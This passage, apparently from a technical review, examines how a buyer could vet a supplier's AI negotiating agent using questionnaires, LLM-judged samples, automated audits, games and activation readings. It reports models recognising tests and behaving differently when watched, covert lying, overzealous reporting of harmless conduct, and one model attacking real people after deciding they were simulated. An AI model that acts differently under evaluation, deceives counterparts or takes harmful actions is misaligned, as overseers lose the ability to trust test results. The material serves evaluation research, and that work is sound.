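| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | – | 0.13 | 0.51 |

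Questionnaire scores and human ratings had an average correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Llama 4 Maverick, for example, rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. A developer who used the questionnaire as a gate to find cautious agents would have badly misjudged this model.

Unreliable ratings can hold a correlation down just as an unreliable questionnaire can. Contreras estimated the reliability of the ratings by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and comparing them. The standard correction is

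r_corrected = r_observed / √(r_xx × r_yy)

where r_xx is the reliability of the questionnaire and r_yy is the reliability of the ratings. For guardedness, r_yy was 0.62 and r_xx was close to 1, so the correction divides −0.14 by about 0.79 and gives −0.18. Noisy ratings therefore can't explain the failure on guardedness, which was the trait that people rated most reliably.

For verbosity, r_yy was only 0.31, and the same correction raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.71. Verbosity is the only trait for which the questionnaire seems to have worked, but the evidence is weak. The confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-rated verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

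Contreras could easily have missed a moderate link for any single trait, because it tested 25 models and reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50. The replies were also ordinary chat, and an agent in a long negotiation might behave differently. But the narrow interval around the average makes it unlikely that the questionnaire tracks these five traits even moderately well overall.

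### When a language model checks the questionnaire

Checking a questionnaire against LLM judges is faster and cheaper than using human raters, but it could give misleading results. For responsiveness, the models' self-ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A gatekeeper that used only LLM judges would therefore think the questionnaire was better at picking out responsive agents than the human ratings indicate.

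Using several judges and checking that they agree would not solve this, because they may share the same bias. The problem also remained when Contreras controlled for the length and formatting of the replies. The judges did show a bias when rating verbosity, as their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

The warning rests on one trait out of five, and the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just significant (p = 0.04), without adjustment for the number of comparisons. The result is still a good reason to compare an LLM judge with human raters before using it to approve a questionnaire. Yang and colleagues made this comparison for the scenario test ActTraitBench, where GPT-5.4 scores the answers. On 200 answers, the judge matched the human raters exactly 64% of the time and was within one point on a five-point scale 98.5% of the time.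 Agreement was probably easier there because the judge had a detailed scoring guide and short answers that began with a number.

### Why self-description and conduct come apart

The choice of questionnaire explains part of the gap. Specific items predicted behavior much better than the Big Five when they were in the same conversation as the task. But writing items about language models was not enough, since Contreras's items averaged only 0.09. This rules out the idea that the Big Five failed only because psychologists designed it for people. Contreras's traits are still broad, though, so a questionnaire about something narrower, such as overstating costs in supplier negotiations, might still predict behavior.

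Context explains another part of the mismatch between self-reports and behaviour. On sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar self-reports in both conversations (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other, so a questionnaire had no stable tendency to detect, at least across these settings. Context doesn't explain the mismatch on implicit bias, where behaviour was almost identical across conversations (correlation 0.98) and the models' stated intentions still predicted it in the wrong direction.

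Training may also have taught models how to describe themselves without making their behavior match the description. Han and colleagues compared six small models before and after instruction tuning. The tuned versions rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, describe in more detail how this could happen. They gave eight open-weight models questionnaires on the Big Five and on ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. They then measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to 104 real requests for advice or conversation. An earlier study had linked the replies to traits and values by asking 681 people how close each reply was to their own thinking.

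The study ranked each model's traits or values twice, once by questionnaire score and once by the probability the model assigned to matching replies. Two questionnaires on the same subject gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for the Big Five. Questionnaire rankings correlated much less with reply rankings, at 0.11 to 0.31. In people, though, questionnaire profiles did help predict which replies they identified with. However, the probability a model assigns to a ready-made reply may not reflect what it would write on its own.

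The models may have been consistent on the questionnaires because they could tell what each item measured. When Song and colleagues asked them to match items to traits and values, the models scored 0.69 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.09 for the realistic requests and replies. The researchers then reworded the questionnaire items to make what they measured less obvious, for instance by changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". In the original Big Five questionnaire, the trait behind an item accounted for 49% of the variation in a model's answers, compared with 24% after rewording.

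Instruction tuning seems to strengthen this effect, at least for values. In four pairs of models, tuning raised the share of variation explained by the value behind each item from 42% to 61%. With the reworded items, the share stayed at about 45%. Four pairs are too few to confirm this, and the Big Five did not consistently show the same pattern.

ActTraitBench adds evidence about the direction of the gap. Yang and colleagues scored each of 14 models on the Big Five twice, from a questionnaire and from its choices in the scenarios, and averaged the squared differences:

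G = (1/5) Σ (Kᵢ − Dᵢ)²

Here Kᵢ is the questionnaire score for trait i and Dᵢ is the score from the model's decisions, both on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged G over three runs. G was 0.445 for people, which corresponds to a typical difference of about two-thirds of a point. Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the largest, at 2.17. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model had the smallest gap, but it mostly scored near the middle of the scale on both measures, so a small gap doesn't always mean that a model can describe its own behavior accurately.

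In 13 of the 14 models, self-rated neuroticism was lower than the score from the scenarios. GLM-5 rated itself 1.08, close to the minimum, but scored 3.39 on its decisions in the scenarios. People averaged 2.82 on the self-rating and 2.89 on the scenarios. Training that rewarded models for sounding calm could explain the gap. It could also mean that the scenarios don't measure neuroticism in models the way they do in people.

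Training probably explains why the profiles are so flattering, and context explains why the same model can keep its position in one conversation and abandon it in the next. Both explanations can be true. The clearest way to separate them would be to follow one model through training while measuring both its self-reports and its conduct as an agent, which none of these studies did.

### Uses that survive

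Contreras advises against relying on the new questionnaire to certify a model as safe or to choose between models. The same caution applies to the Big Five, which has even less evidence behind it. A gatekeeper could still use self-reports for more modest purposes.

Questionnaire scores can help decide what to test. If the supplier's agent agrees that it would overstate its costs to get a better price, and doesn't simply agree with every statement, the manufacturer has a good reason to test whether it does so. A denial is much weaker evidence, because training may have produced it. The manufacturer could therefore add tests after unfavourable answers, but it should not reduce testing because of favourable ones.

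Self-reports can also help check an agent's configuration, because persona instructions usually show up clearly in a model's answers. If a supplier says it instructed its agent to be cautious and the agent describes itself as reckless, something may be wrong with the set-up. If the agent describes itself as cautious, that is weaker evidence that it will act cautiously. In ActTraitBench, 12 of 14 models followed an assigned persona more closely in the questionnaire than in their decisions.

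Questions about conduct may also be useful as reminders. Yang and colleagues had models state their personality, say which traits mattered in the situation and plan a consistent response before deciding. This reduced the average gap by 21% across 13 models, though they tested it only once per model. An operator could add a similar step to its own agent, but would have to test whether the step makes the agent negotiate more honestly.

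## Measuring tendencies from behaviour and from a model's internal activity

To find out whether the supplier's agent negotiates honestly, the manufacturer can observe its behaviour instead of giving it a questionnaire. The manufacturer can give the agent written scenarios and have someone rate its replies, or have it play a game with moves that are easy to count. A tester with access to the model's internals can also look for the tendency in the numbers the model computes as it writes.

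### Rated samples

A rated sample starts with a situation that allows the behaviour but doesn't require it. In the earlier example, the supplier's agent has a private cost of $80 per part. When the buyer asks about the cost, the agent can tell the truth, decline to answer or name a higher figure. If the tester told the agent to name a higher figure, the test would only measure obedience.

The tester runs the situation many times because the agent may act differently each time. An agent that lies in 3% of negotiations has about a 5% chance of completing 100 without lying, so 100 runs without a lie only suggest that the rate is below about 3%. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs.

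People or LLM judges then rate each transcript on a written scale, and the tester checks whether they agree. Petrova and Burden (2026) did this in *Pressure Reveals Character* for 24 models and 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. In one scenario, the model has criticised the finances of a business plan, and the user then claims to have experience at a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism rather than deferring to the claimed authority.

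Claude Opus 4.5 scored every transcript from 1 to 5, and five people rated each of 50 transcripts as a check. The people agreed fairly well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Claude's scores correlated at 0.84 with the people's average scores.

However, when the researchers sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, as a gate might, the judge and the people chose the same category only 70% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary mix, because the researchers had deliberately included 30 borderline transcripts. The judge and the people also rarely identified the same faults (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so a manufacturer that rejected a supplier because of the judge's rating might struggle to give a reliable reason.

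Across 24 very different models, those that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others, with self-preservation as the main exception. This pattern may not hold among agents that share a model and differ only in their instructions, so a gatekeeper may not be able to save money by testing a few behaviours and assuming the rest.

### Automated audits from AI laboratories

AI laboratories now use language models to run most of this process. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a short scenario description, and an auditor model acts it out by playing the user and inventing tool results. A judge model then rates the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, to limit the effect of any one model's biases. The results gave slight evidence that some judges favoured their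 own model family.

Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because many of the scenarios aren't designed to bring out the behaviour being scored. A gatekeeper therefore can't read a deception score of 0.1 as a 10% chance of deception, and a fixed cut-off would mean little. Models also reacted to how a story was told, and some tried to report a company for "wrongdoing" even when it was only dumping clean water into the ocean.

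Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, including some about collusion between agents, and made the tests more realistic so that fewer models would recognise them as tests. The more realistic versions hid the opportunities to misbehave among ordinary material, and some models missed them. A model can therefore score low either because it held back or because it overlooked the opportunity.

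Bloom, a companion tool, measures one chosen behaviour in depth. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four steps:

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour and works out what would count as an example.
2. It writes scenarios that could bring the behaviour out.
3. Another model acts out each scenario with the model under test.
4. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

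The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. On 40 transcripts, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the researchers' hand labels.

In a second check, closer to the manufacturer's problem, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to show one of ten odd behaviours, then compared each model with the same model without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the behaviours, although the models running and judging the test never saw the instructions. For the tenth, self-promotion, the model promoted itself about as much without the instruction. This suggests that a gatekeeper could detect some hidden instructions in a supplier's agent from its conduct alone, but the researchers knew which behaviour to look for.

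The results also depend on which model acts out the scenarios. For one odd behaviour, growing peppiness, the gap between the two versions was only 1 point with GPT-5 in that role and about 6 points with other models. If a test finds no problem, the reason could therefore be that the model acting out the scenarios was a weak tester.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own tests for sycophancy, self-preservation and other tendencies on the other's public models. The companies ran the tests with some safeguards switched off, which a supplier is unlikely to allow.

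Judge models may also refuse to rate a transcript. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), which used Petri, Claude Opus 5 declined to rate the auditor's conduct in 126 of 893 transcripts. Most of the 126 involved cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A gatekeeper that drops the missing ratings may lose the cases it most needs to review.

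### Whether rated samples forecast behaviour in use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) provides the best evidence that rated samples predict behaviour. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An LLM judge counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers compared these forecasts with the rates in real use.

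Across three releases, forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation may reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

The forecasts were more useful when behaviour changed. They predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen for their difficulty, got the direction right in 7.

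The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses web search as a calculator. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Agents that rely on tools and outside records are especially prone to this problem.

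A manufacturer could copy the method by removing other suppliers' confidential details from past negotiations, replaying the openings, and letting the supplier's agent write the next message. Public chat data would work less well. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, but errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks than for other kinds.

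Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 11 models by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies to ordinary chats. The ranking almost matched Petri's, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Both methods may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failings such as made-up facts, in which case it would be a poor guide to rare and serious acts. The researchers don't know which explanation is right, so a gatekeeper worried about one serious act should test for that act directly.

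### Games and strategy fingerprints

In a game, the tester can count moves instead of judging words. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used three social dilemmas, where individuals can gain by acting selfishly but everyone loses if all of them do:

- Public goods: each player keeps a point or puts it in a pot, which the game doubles and splits equally. In a group of four, a contributor gets back only half of each point contributed. But if everyone contributes, each player ends up with two points, compared with one if nobody does.
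- Collective risk: everyone gets two points if at least half the players give up one point to prevent a disaster. Players who don't contribute keep their point.
- Common pool: players harvest a shared stock that regrows. A greedy player takes twice as much as a restrained one, and the stock disappears for good if everyone is greedy in the first round.

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. The instructions asked for either a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", or a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

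Because each strategy was a program, the researchers could run it against everything its opponents might do. In a four-player game, a player has three opponents and learns only how many players cooperated in the last round. The number of cooperating opponents can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so each past round has four possible outcomes. There is one possible history before the first round, 4 before the second, 4² before the third, and so on. Over seven rounds, this gives

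1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461

histories. For each one, the researchers recorded how often the strategy cooperated over 30 runs, since some strategies were partly random. The resulting list of 5,461 numbers between 0 and 1 is the strategy's behavioural fingerprint.

To measure how far apart a model's collective and selfish strategies were, the researchers calculated

Δ = ‖x̄_C − x̄_S‖ / √tr(Σ)

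x̄_C and x̄_S are the average fingerprints of the collective and selfish strategies, and the top of the fraction is the distance between them. The matrix Σ describes how fingerprints vary within the two sets, and tr(Σ) adds up the variances of all 5,461 numbers in a fingerprint. The bottom of the fraction is therefore the typical distance between a strategy and the average of its own set. When Δ is 1, the gap between the two attitudes equals the typical spread within each.

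| Game | Model | Cooperation, collective | Cooperation, selfish | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude | 68% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Public goods | Gemini | 39% | 14% | 0.9 |
| Public goods | GPT | 67% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Collective risk | Claude | 79% | 19% | 1.7 |
| Collective risk | Gemini | 70% | 22% | 1.3 |
| Collective risk | GPT | 91% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Common pool | Claude | 51% | 28% | 0.7 |
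| Common pool | Gemini | 33% | 12% | 0.6 |
| Common pool | GPT | 67% | 15% | 1.4 |

The same instruction led to different strategies in different models. In the public goods game, Gemini's typical collective strategy was close to cooperating only if all three opponents had just cooperated, while Claude's and GPT's were close to cooperating if at least one had. A supplier's assurance that it told its agent to be cooperative therefore means little unless the manufacturer knows how that model responds to that instruction.

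Willis and colleagues then put each model's strategies into groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 for 20-round games, varying the share of collective strategies. They scored each group's total points from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did best. They scored well even when every strategy was selfish, while Claude's and GPT's scores fell sharply when the share of collective strategies dropped to around 40%. This is surprising because Gemini had the least cooperative collective fingerprints. But its selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' in every round except the last. Three-quarters of the numbers in a fingerprint describe the last round, so the average cooperation rate gave too little weight to the earlier rounds, where cooperation mattered most to the group.

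Group size also affected scores. In the common pool game, Gemini's groups of four scored well with any mix of strategies, but at 64 even an all-collective group reached only about 0.5. A gatekeeper that tested Gemini only in groups of four would have missed this drop. All-collective groups of Claude or GPT strategies did well at every size. In the collective risk game, Claude needed about 40% collective strategies to do well, compared with 45% for GPT and 50% for Gemini, and mostly selfish groups did worse as they grew.

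The researchers also simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and scores fell to between 0.04 and 0.23. In groups of four, scores stayed between 0.57 and 0.91.

These games leave out much of what happens in a negotiation. Players have only two possible moves, can't talk and don't know who did what, so no one can build a reputation or punish a particular cheat. The strategies respond to earlier moves but can't be rewritten during a game. A supplier's agent would bargain in words, recognise its counterpart and perhaps change its approach partway through.

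The fingerprint is also easy to compute only because the strategies are programs. Sampling a live agent 30 times for each of 5,461 histories would take about 164,000 decisions. A manufacturer could ask a supplier to submit a fixed bidding program for a simple auction, then read and test it in advance, but this would be much harder for open-ended bargaining.

### Reading a trait from activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Some traits seem to correspond to a direction in these numbers. Researchers have called such directions persona vectors since 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the search for one can start with only a plain-language description of the trait.

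Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They wrote five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it, and combined each with 50 moral dilemmas. After using an LLM judge to drop pairs of answers that didn't clearly differ, they averaged the activations for each kind of answer at one layer and subtracted:

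v = (average for altruistic answers) − (average for non-altruistic answers)

To measure the trait in a new answer, they multiplied each of its activations by the corresponding number in v and added up the results. With only two activations, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give v = (2, 0), and an answer with activations (2, 5) would score 2 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 4. A higher score means the answer lies further in the altruistic direction.

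Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes shifts its behaviour. In a game where the model could give away any part of $100, it normally gave $15 on average, and up to $55 after a strong push towards altruism. Pushing it away from altruism had weak and erratic effects, and a very strong push made it offer more. A low altruism reading may therefore not indicate selfishness.

When Sun and Zhang used the same method to push the model towards forgiveness, the judge rated its answers as more forgiving, but in several games its choices became less forgiving. The model talked about rebuilding trust while sending its partner only about $30. An LLM judge that rates an agent's tone could likewise misjudge how the agent acts.

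Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, shifted the Big Five traits of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The players announced a move before each round, and the researchers counted it as a lie if the model then played a different one. Without the trait shift, the model lied in 70% of rounds. Making it more agreeable cut this to 0% against an altruistic opponent and 10% against a selfish one.

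The agreeable model was also easier to exploit. It cooperated 44% of the time against an opponent that always betrayed it, up from 0% before it was made agreeable. The supplier would therefore have good reason not to send such an agent, even though the manufacturer might like to admit it.

Shifting a trait shows that the direction affects behaviour, but a gate requires an accurate reading of the model without any shift. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) estimates a model's default level of a trait by finding where the activations for its neutral answers fall between those for answers that show the trait and answers that avoid it. If a judge scores the two extremes at 90 and 20 and the neutral activations lie halfway between them, the model gets 55.

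This method gave more consistent scores than a questionnaire. Across ten rewordings, its extraversion score for Qwen 2.5-7B had a standard deviation of 2.5 points out of 100, compared with 12.8 for a 120-item questionnaire. But the average scores were about 43 and 67 respectively, and Ma and colleagues did not test which better predicted the model's behaviour.

A measurement taken from activations can also have the same weaknesses as a questionnaire. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then looked for directions in the model's activations that matched the scores. The directions clearly separated words linked to high and low levels of each trait. But when they tried to use the directions to shift the model's own answers, a character description in the prompt cancelled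 the effect. The directions may mostly track how the model represents the idea of a trait.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, examined 53 traits in two open-weight models. Nine concerned work as an agent, including collaborative, ethical and opportunistic behaviour. Both models showed all nine strongly by default, so a gatekeeper would learn little from these traits about how the two models differ.

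The manufacturer usually couldn't take any of these readings, because the supplier's agent runs on someone else's computers and only its messages reach the manufacturer. If the agent uses a closed model, even the supplier can't see the activations. If it uses an open-weight model, the manufacturer could download a copy, but would also need the supplier's instructions, the agent's memory, and proof that the real agent matched the copy.

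### Choosing between the methods

| | Rated samples | Games | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Days to write and check scenarios, then a run and a rating for each sample | Low for a few moves or a submitted program, high for a live agent's full fingerprint | About 2 GPU-hours per model for the Big Five, or about 10 per trait for a full sweep of shifts |
| Access needed | Exchange of messages | Exchange of messages, or the strategy's code | The model's internals |
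| Situations covered | Any that the tester can write or replay | Those with fixed moves and payoffs | Mostly single answers and simple games so far |
| Evidence of predicting behaviour in use | Useful forecasts for ChatGPT, with some large errors | Untested outside the games | Shifts change moves in games, but readings are untested as forecasts |

Rated samples are the most practical choice for the manufacturer, which can make them more objective by setting some facts in advance, as in games. If it sets the agent's private cost at $80, a program can count how often the agent states a different cost. People or LLM judges then need to rate only the harder cases, such as a reply that misleads the buyer about the cost without stating a false one.

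## Whether a test result still holds once the agent is inside

The supplier's agent may have stated its costs honestly in every test but stop doing so once the manufacturer lets it in. It may have noticed it was being tested and changed its behavior. Weeks of exchanges with other agents may change how it responds. The supplier may also connect a different agent from the one it submitted.

### What a result covers

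Before relying on a result, the manufacturer needs to know what it applies to.

| What the tester examined | Example | What puts the result out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | A developer's published safety tests | A new version of the model |
| The model with its instructions and tools | A fresh copy of the supplier's agent | A new model version, or any edit to the instructions, tools or surrounding software |
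| One running copy with its memory | The copy that will negotiate, including its notes from earlier talks | Any of these changes, or new material in its memory |

Testing the running copy comes closest to testing the agent the manufacturer will deal with. But the result goes out of date soonest, because the agent's memory changes with every conversation.

A small edit to an agent's instructions can invalidate a test result. Suppose a supplier's agent completes 300 test negotiations without overstating the supplier's $80 cost, which suggests that it overstates the cost less than about 1% of the time. A week later, the supplier adds one line to the instructions: "Buyers should believe that our costs are at least $95." The model, tools and memory are the same, but the 300 runs are now almost no guide to how often the agent will lie.

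Instructions can affect how agents behave even when they don't mention conduct. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026), seven models planned a project in a group chat. Each agent's instructions were two lines giving only a neutral name and a list of the other agents. LLM judges noted which of five behaviours, such as taking the lead or agreeing, each message showed. The agents' behaviour profiles had an average similarity of 0.56, where 1 means the same mix of behaviours. Removing the two lines raised this to 0.89, so at least some of the agents must have changed their behaviour considerably. Using real model names instead of neutral ones raised it from 0.56 to 0.77.

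The test setting also affects the result. In the group, 64.3% of messages showed at least one of the five behaviours, compared with 4.2% when each agent worked alone. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent on its own has nobody to agree with. But technical detail, which needs no partner, also fell from 39% of messages in the group to 4% alone. The manufacturer should therefore test the agent against a counterpart that bargains back.

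### Test recognition

Test recognition means a model notices that someone is probably evaluating it. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) studied how it affects models' questionnaire answers in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch, so larger batches gave a model more clues that it was taking a personality test. Five random items were enough for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 to recognise a personality survey more than 90% of the time.

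As the number of questions asked at once rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end of every trait. The average shift was 0.82 points, or 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. Its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41, so a manufacturer with a cut-off of 4.0 would reject the model when asking one question at a time but admit it when asking twenty at once.

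Larger batches also let a model match its answers to one another, which could explain part of the shift. But GPT-4's answers to single questions also became more flattering when the researchers told it that it was taking a Big Five test. This had about as large an effect as asking five questions at once. Wording every item in reverse roughly halved the shift, so a tendency to agree with statements can't fully explain it.

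These models are now obsolete, but the shift tended to be larger in the newer ones. Going from 1 item to 10 moved Llama 2's answers by 0.18 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. A supplier that upgraded from Llama 2 to Llama 3 would have changed how its agent responded to a test without editing the agent's instructions.

Recent models also detect many behavioural tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a comparison of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI. They tested whether the models respected warnings, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models' written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, depending on the model.

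Anthropic measures only whether treating the situation as a test shaped one of the model's choices. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge model decides. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the judge found such an effect in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A gatekeeper would also need to know whether the model then behaved better or worse, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this.

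Both sets of figures may be too low. OpenAI's count misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. All six models in OpenAI's comparison respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This may be partly because some models misunderstood the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions.

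An earlier experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggests the opposite. Removing thoughts about a possible test from the models' written reasoning made covert acts such as lying more common, and adding such thoughts made those acts rarer, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

The manufacturer therefore can't correct a test result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Suppose the supplier's agent never lies when it suspects a test, but lies in 10% of the negotiations it takes to be real. If it recognises 80% of tests, the manufacturer would measure a lying rate of 2%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real negotiations, the true rate is 9%. If an agent behaves worse when it suspects a test, the measured rate would be too high instead.

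Comparisons between agents may hold up better than absolute rates. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. This finding rests on only six models, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

A model can also mistake a real situation for part of a test. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unrelated to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people.

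Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. A lie in a test gives the manufacturer good reason to stage the agent or test it further, although the agent may lie less often in real negotiations.

### Drift

An agent that behaved naturally in the test may still change as it works with others. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) reports an experiment on this with copies of one model, Qwen3-122B. In each run, eight copies with the same instructions and settings discussed how to divide a budget, either $10 million in community grants or $5 million for a company's transition to AI. Half the copies received a private brief with one set of priorities, and half received a different brief. In each of 30 rounds,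 every copy had a six-turn conversation with another copy that had the same brief.

Before and after, each copy answered a ten-item Big Five questionnaire, which had nothing to do with budgets. The researchers added up the changes in the five trait scores, ignoring their direction:

d = Σ |score after − score before|

These runs had two kinds of control. In one, the copies received the briefs but had no conversations. In the other, they wrote privately about the budget for 30 rounds, with no partner but the same number of model calls.

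| Condition | Average drift, grants | Average drift, AI transition |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Briefs and solo writing | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs and conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation added about 0.92 points of drift in the grants task and 0.91 in the other, compared with briefs alone. Gaps that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039). But they amount to only about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale, which would usually change a decision only for an agent close to the cut-off. Some copies moved further. One copy, which the researchers picked as typical, went from 4.0 to 3.5 on agreeableness and from 3.5 to 2.5 on extraversion. The matching copy in the briefs-only condition gave the same answers both times.

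It is less clear that contact with other agents caused the change. Solo writing produced about three-quarters of the extra drift, and the remaining difference between conversation and solo writing could be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). A long stretch of work may be enough to shift an agent's answers, even without interacting with other agents.

Random variation also makes up much of the totals. Copies with neither briefs nor conversations drifted by about 1.2 points in one task and 1.0 in the other, although there were only three such runs per task. To check for this, the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the randomness turned off. Copies that had been given only briefs now answered identically both times, while those that had talked still drifted by 1.2 and 1.1 points.

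The direction of the drift depended on the topic. Compared with the briefs-only copies, copies that had discussed grants became more extraverted and more neurotic in their answers, while copies that had discussed the AI transition became less agreeable and less open. The manufacturer therefore couldn't correct for drift in advance. Conversation also increased drift on average in each of five other models, but there were only three runs per condition, so none of these results is conclusive on its own.

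Zheng and colleagues measured the drift immediately after the last round and did not test whether it lasts. Questionnaire scores predict behaviour poorly, so a change in the answers is weak evidence that an agent has become less honest. The budget proposals are more direct evidence that decisions changed. Conversation moved the two halves' proposals further apart, by up to 5.7 percentage points for one item in the AI budget.

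Apart from the solo-writing runs, the evidence on long conversations is older. Zheng and colleagues cite Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024), who found that models follow their instructions less closely as a dialogue goes on, and Laban and colleagues (2025), who found that models become less reliable over many turns. El Kandoussi cites Baltaji and colleagues (2024), who found that agents with assigned cultural personas moved towards a generic average during group discussions.

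Fading instructions are a problem for a gate because a short test ends before the instructions have had time to fade. If the supplier's agent is honest mainly because of one line in its instructions, ten quick test negotiations might not show whether it stays honest on the third day of a long one.

### Substitution

The agent that connects may not be the one that took the test, even if no one is dishonest. The supplier might switch to a cheaper model, or the company that hosts the model might update it under the same name. Even researchers can lose track of which version they used. Zheng and colleagues used one DeepSeek model name for the runs with conversation and another for the briefs-only runs, and did not record the exact versions.

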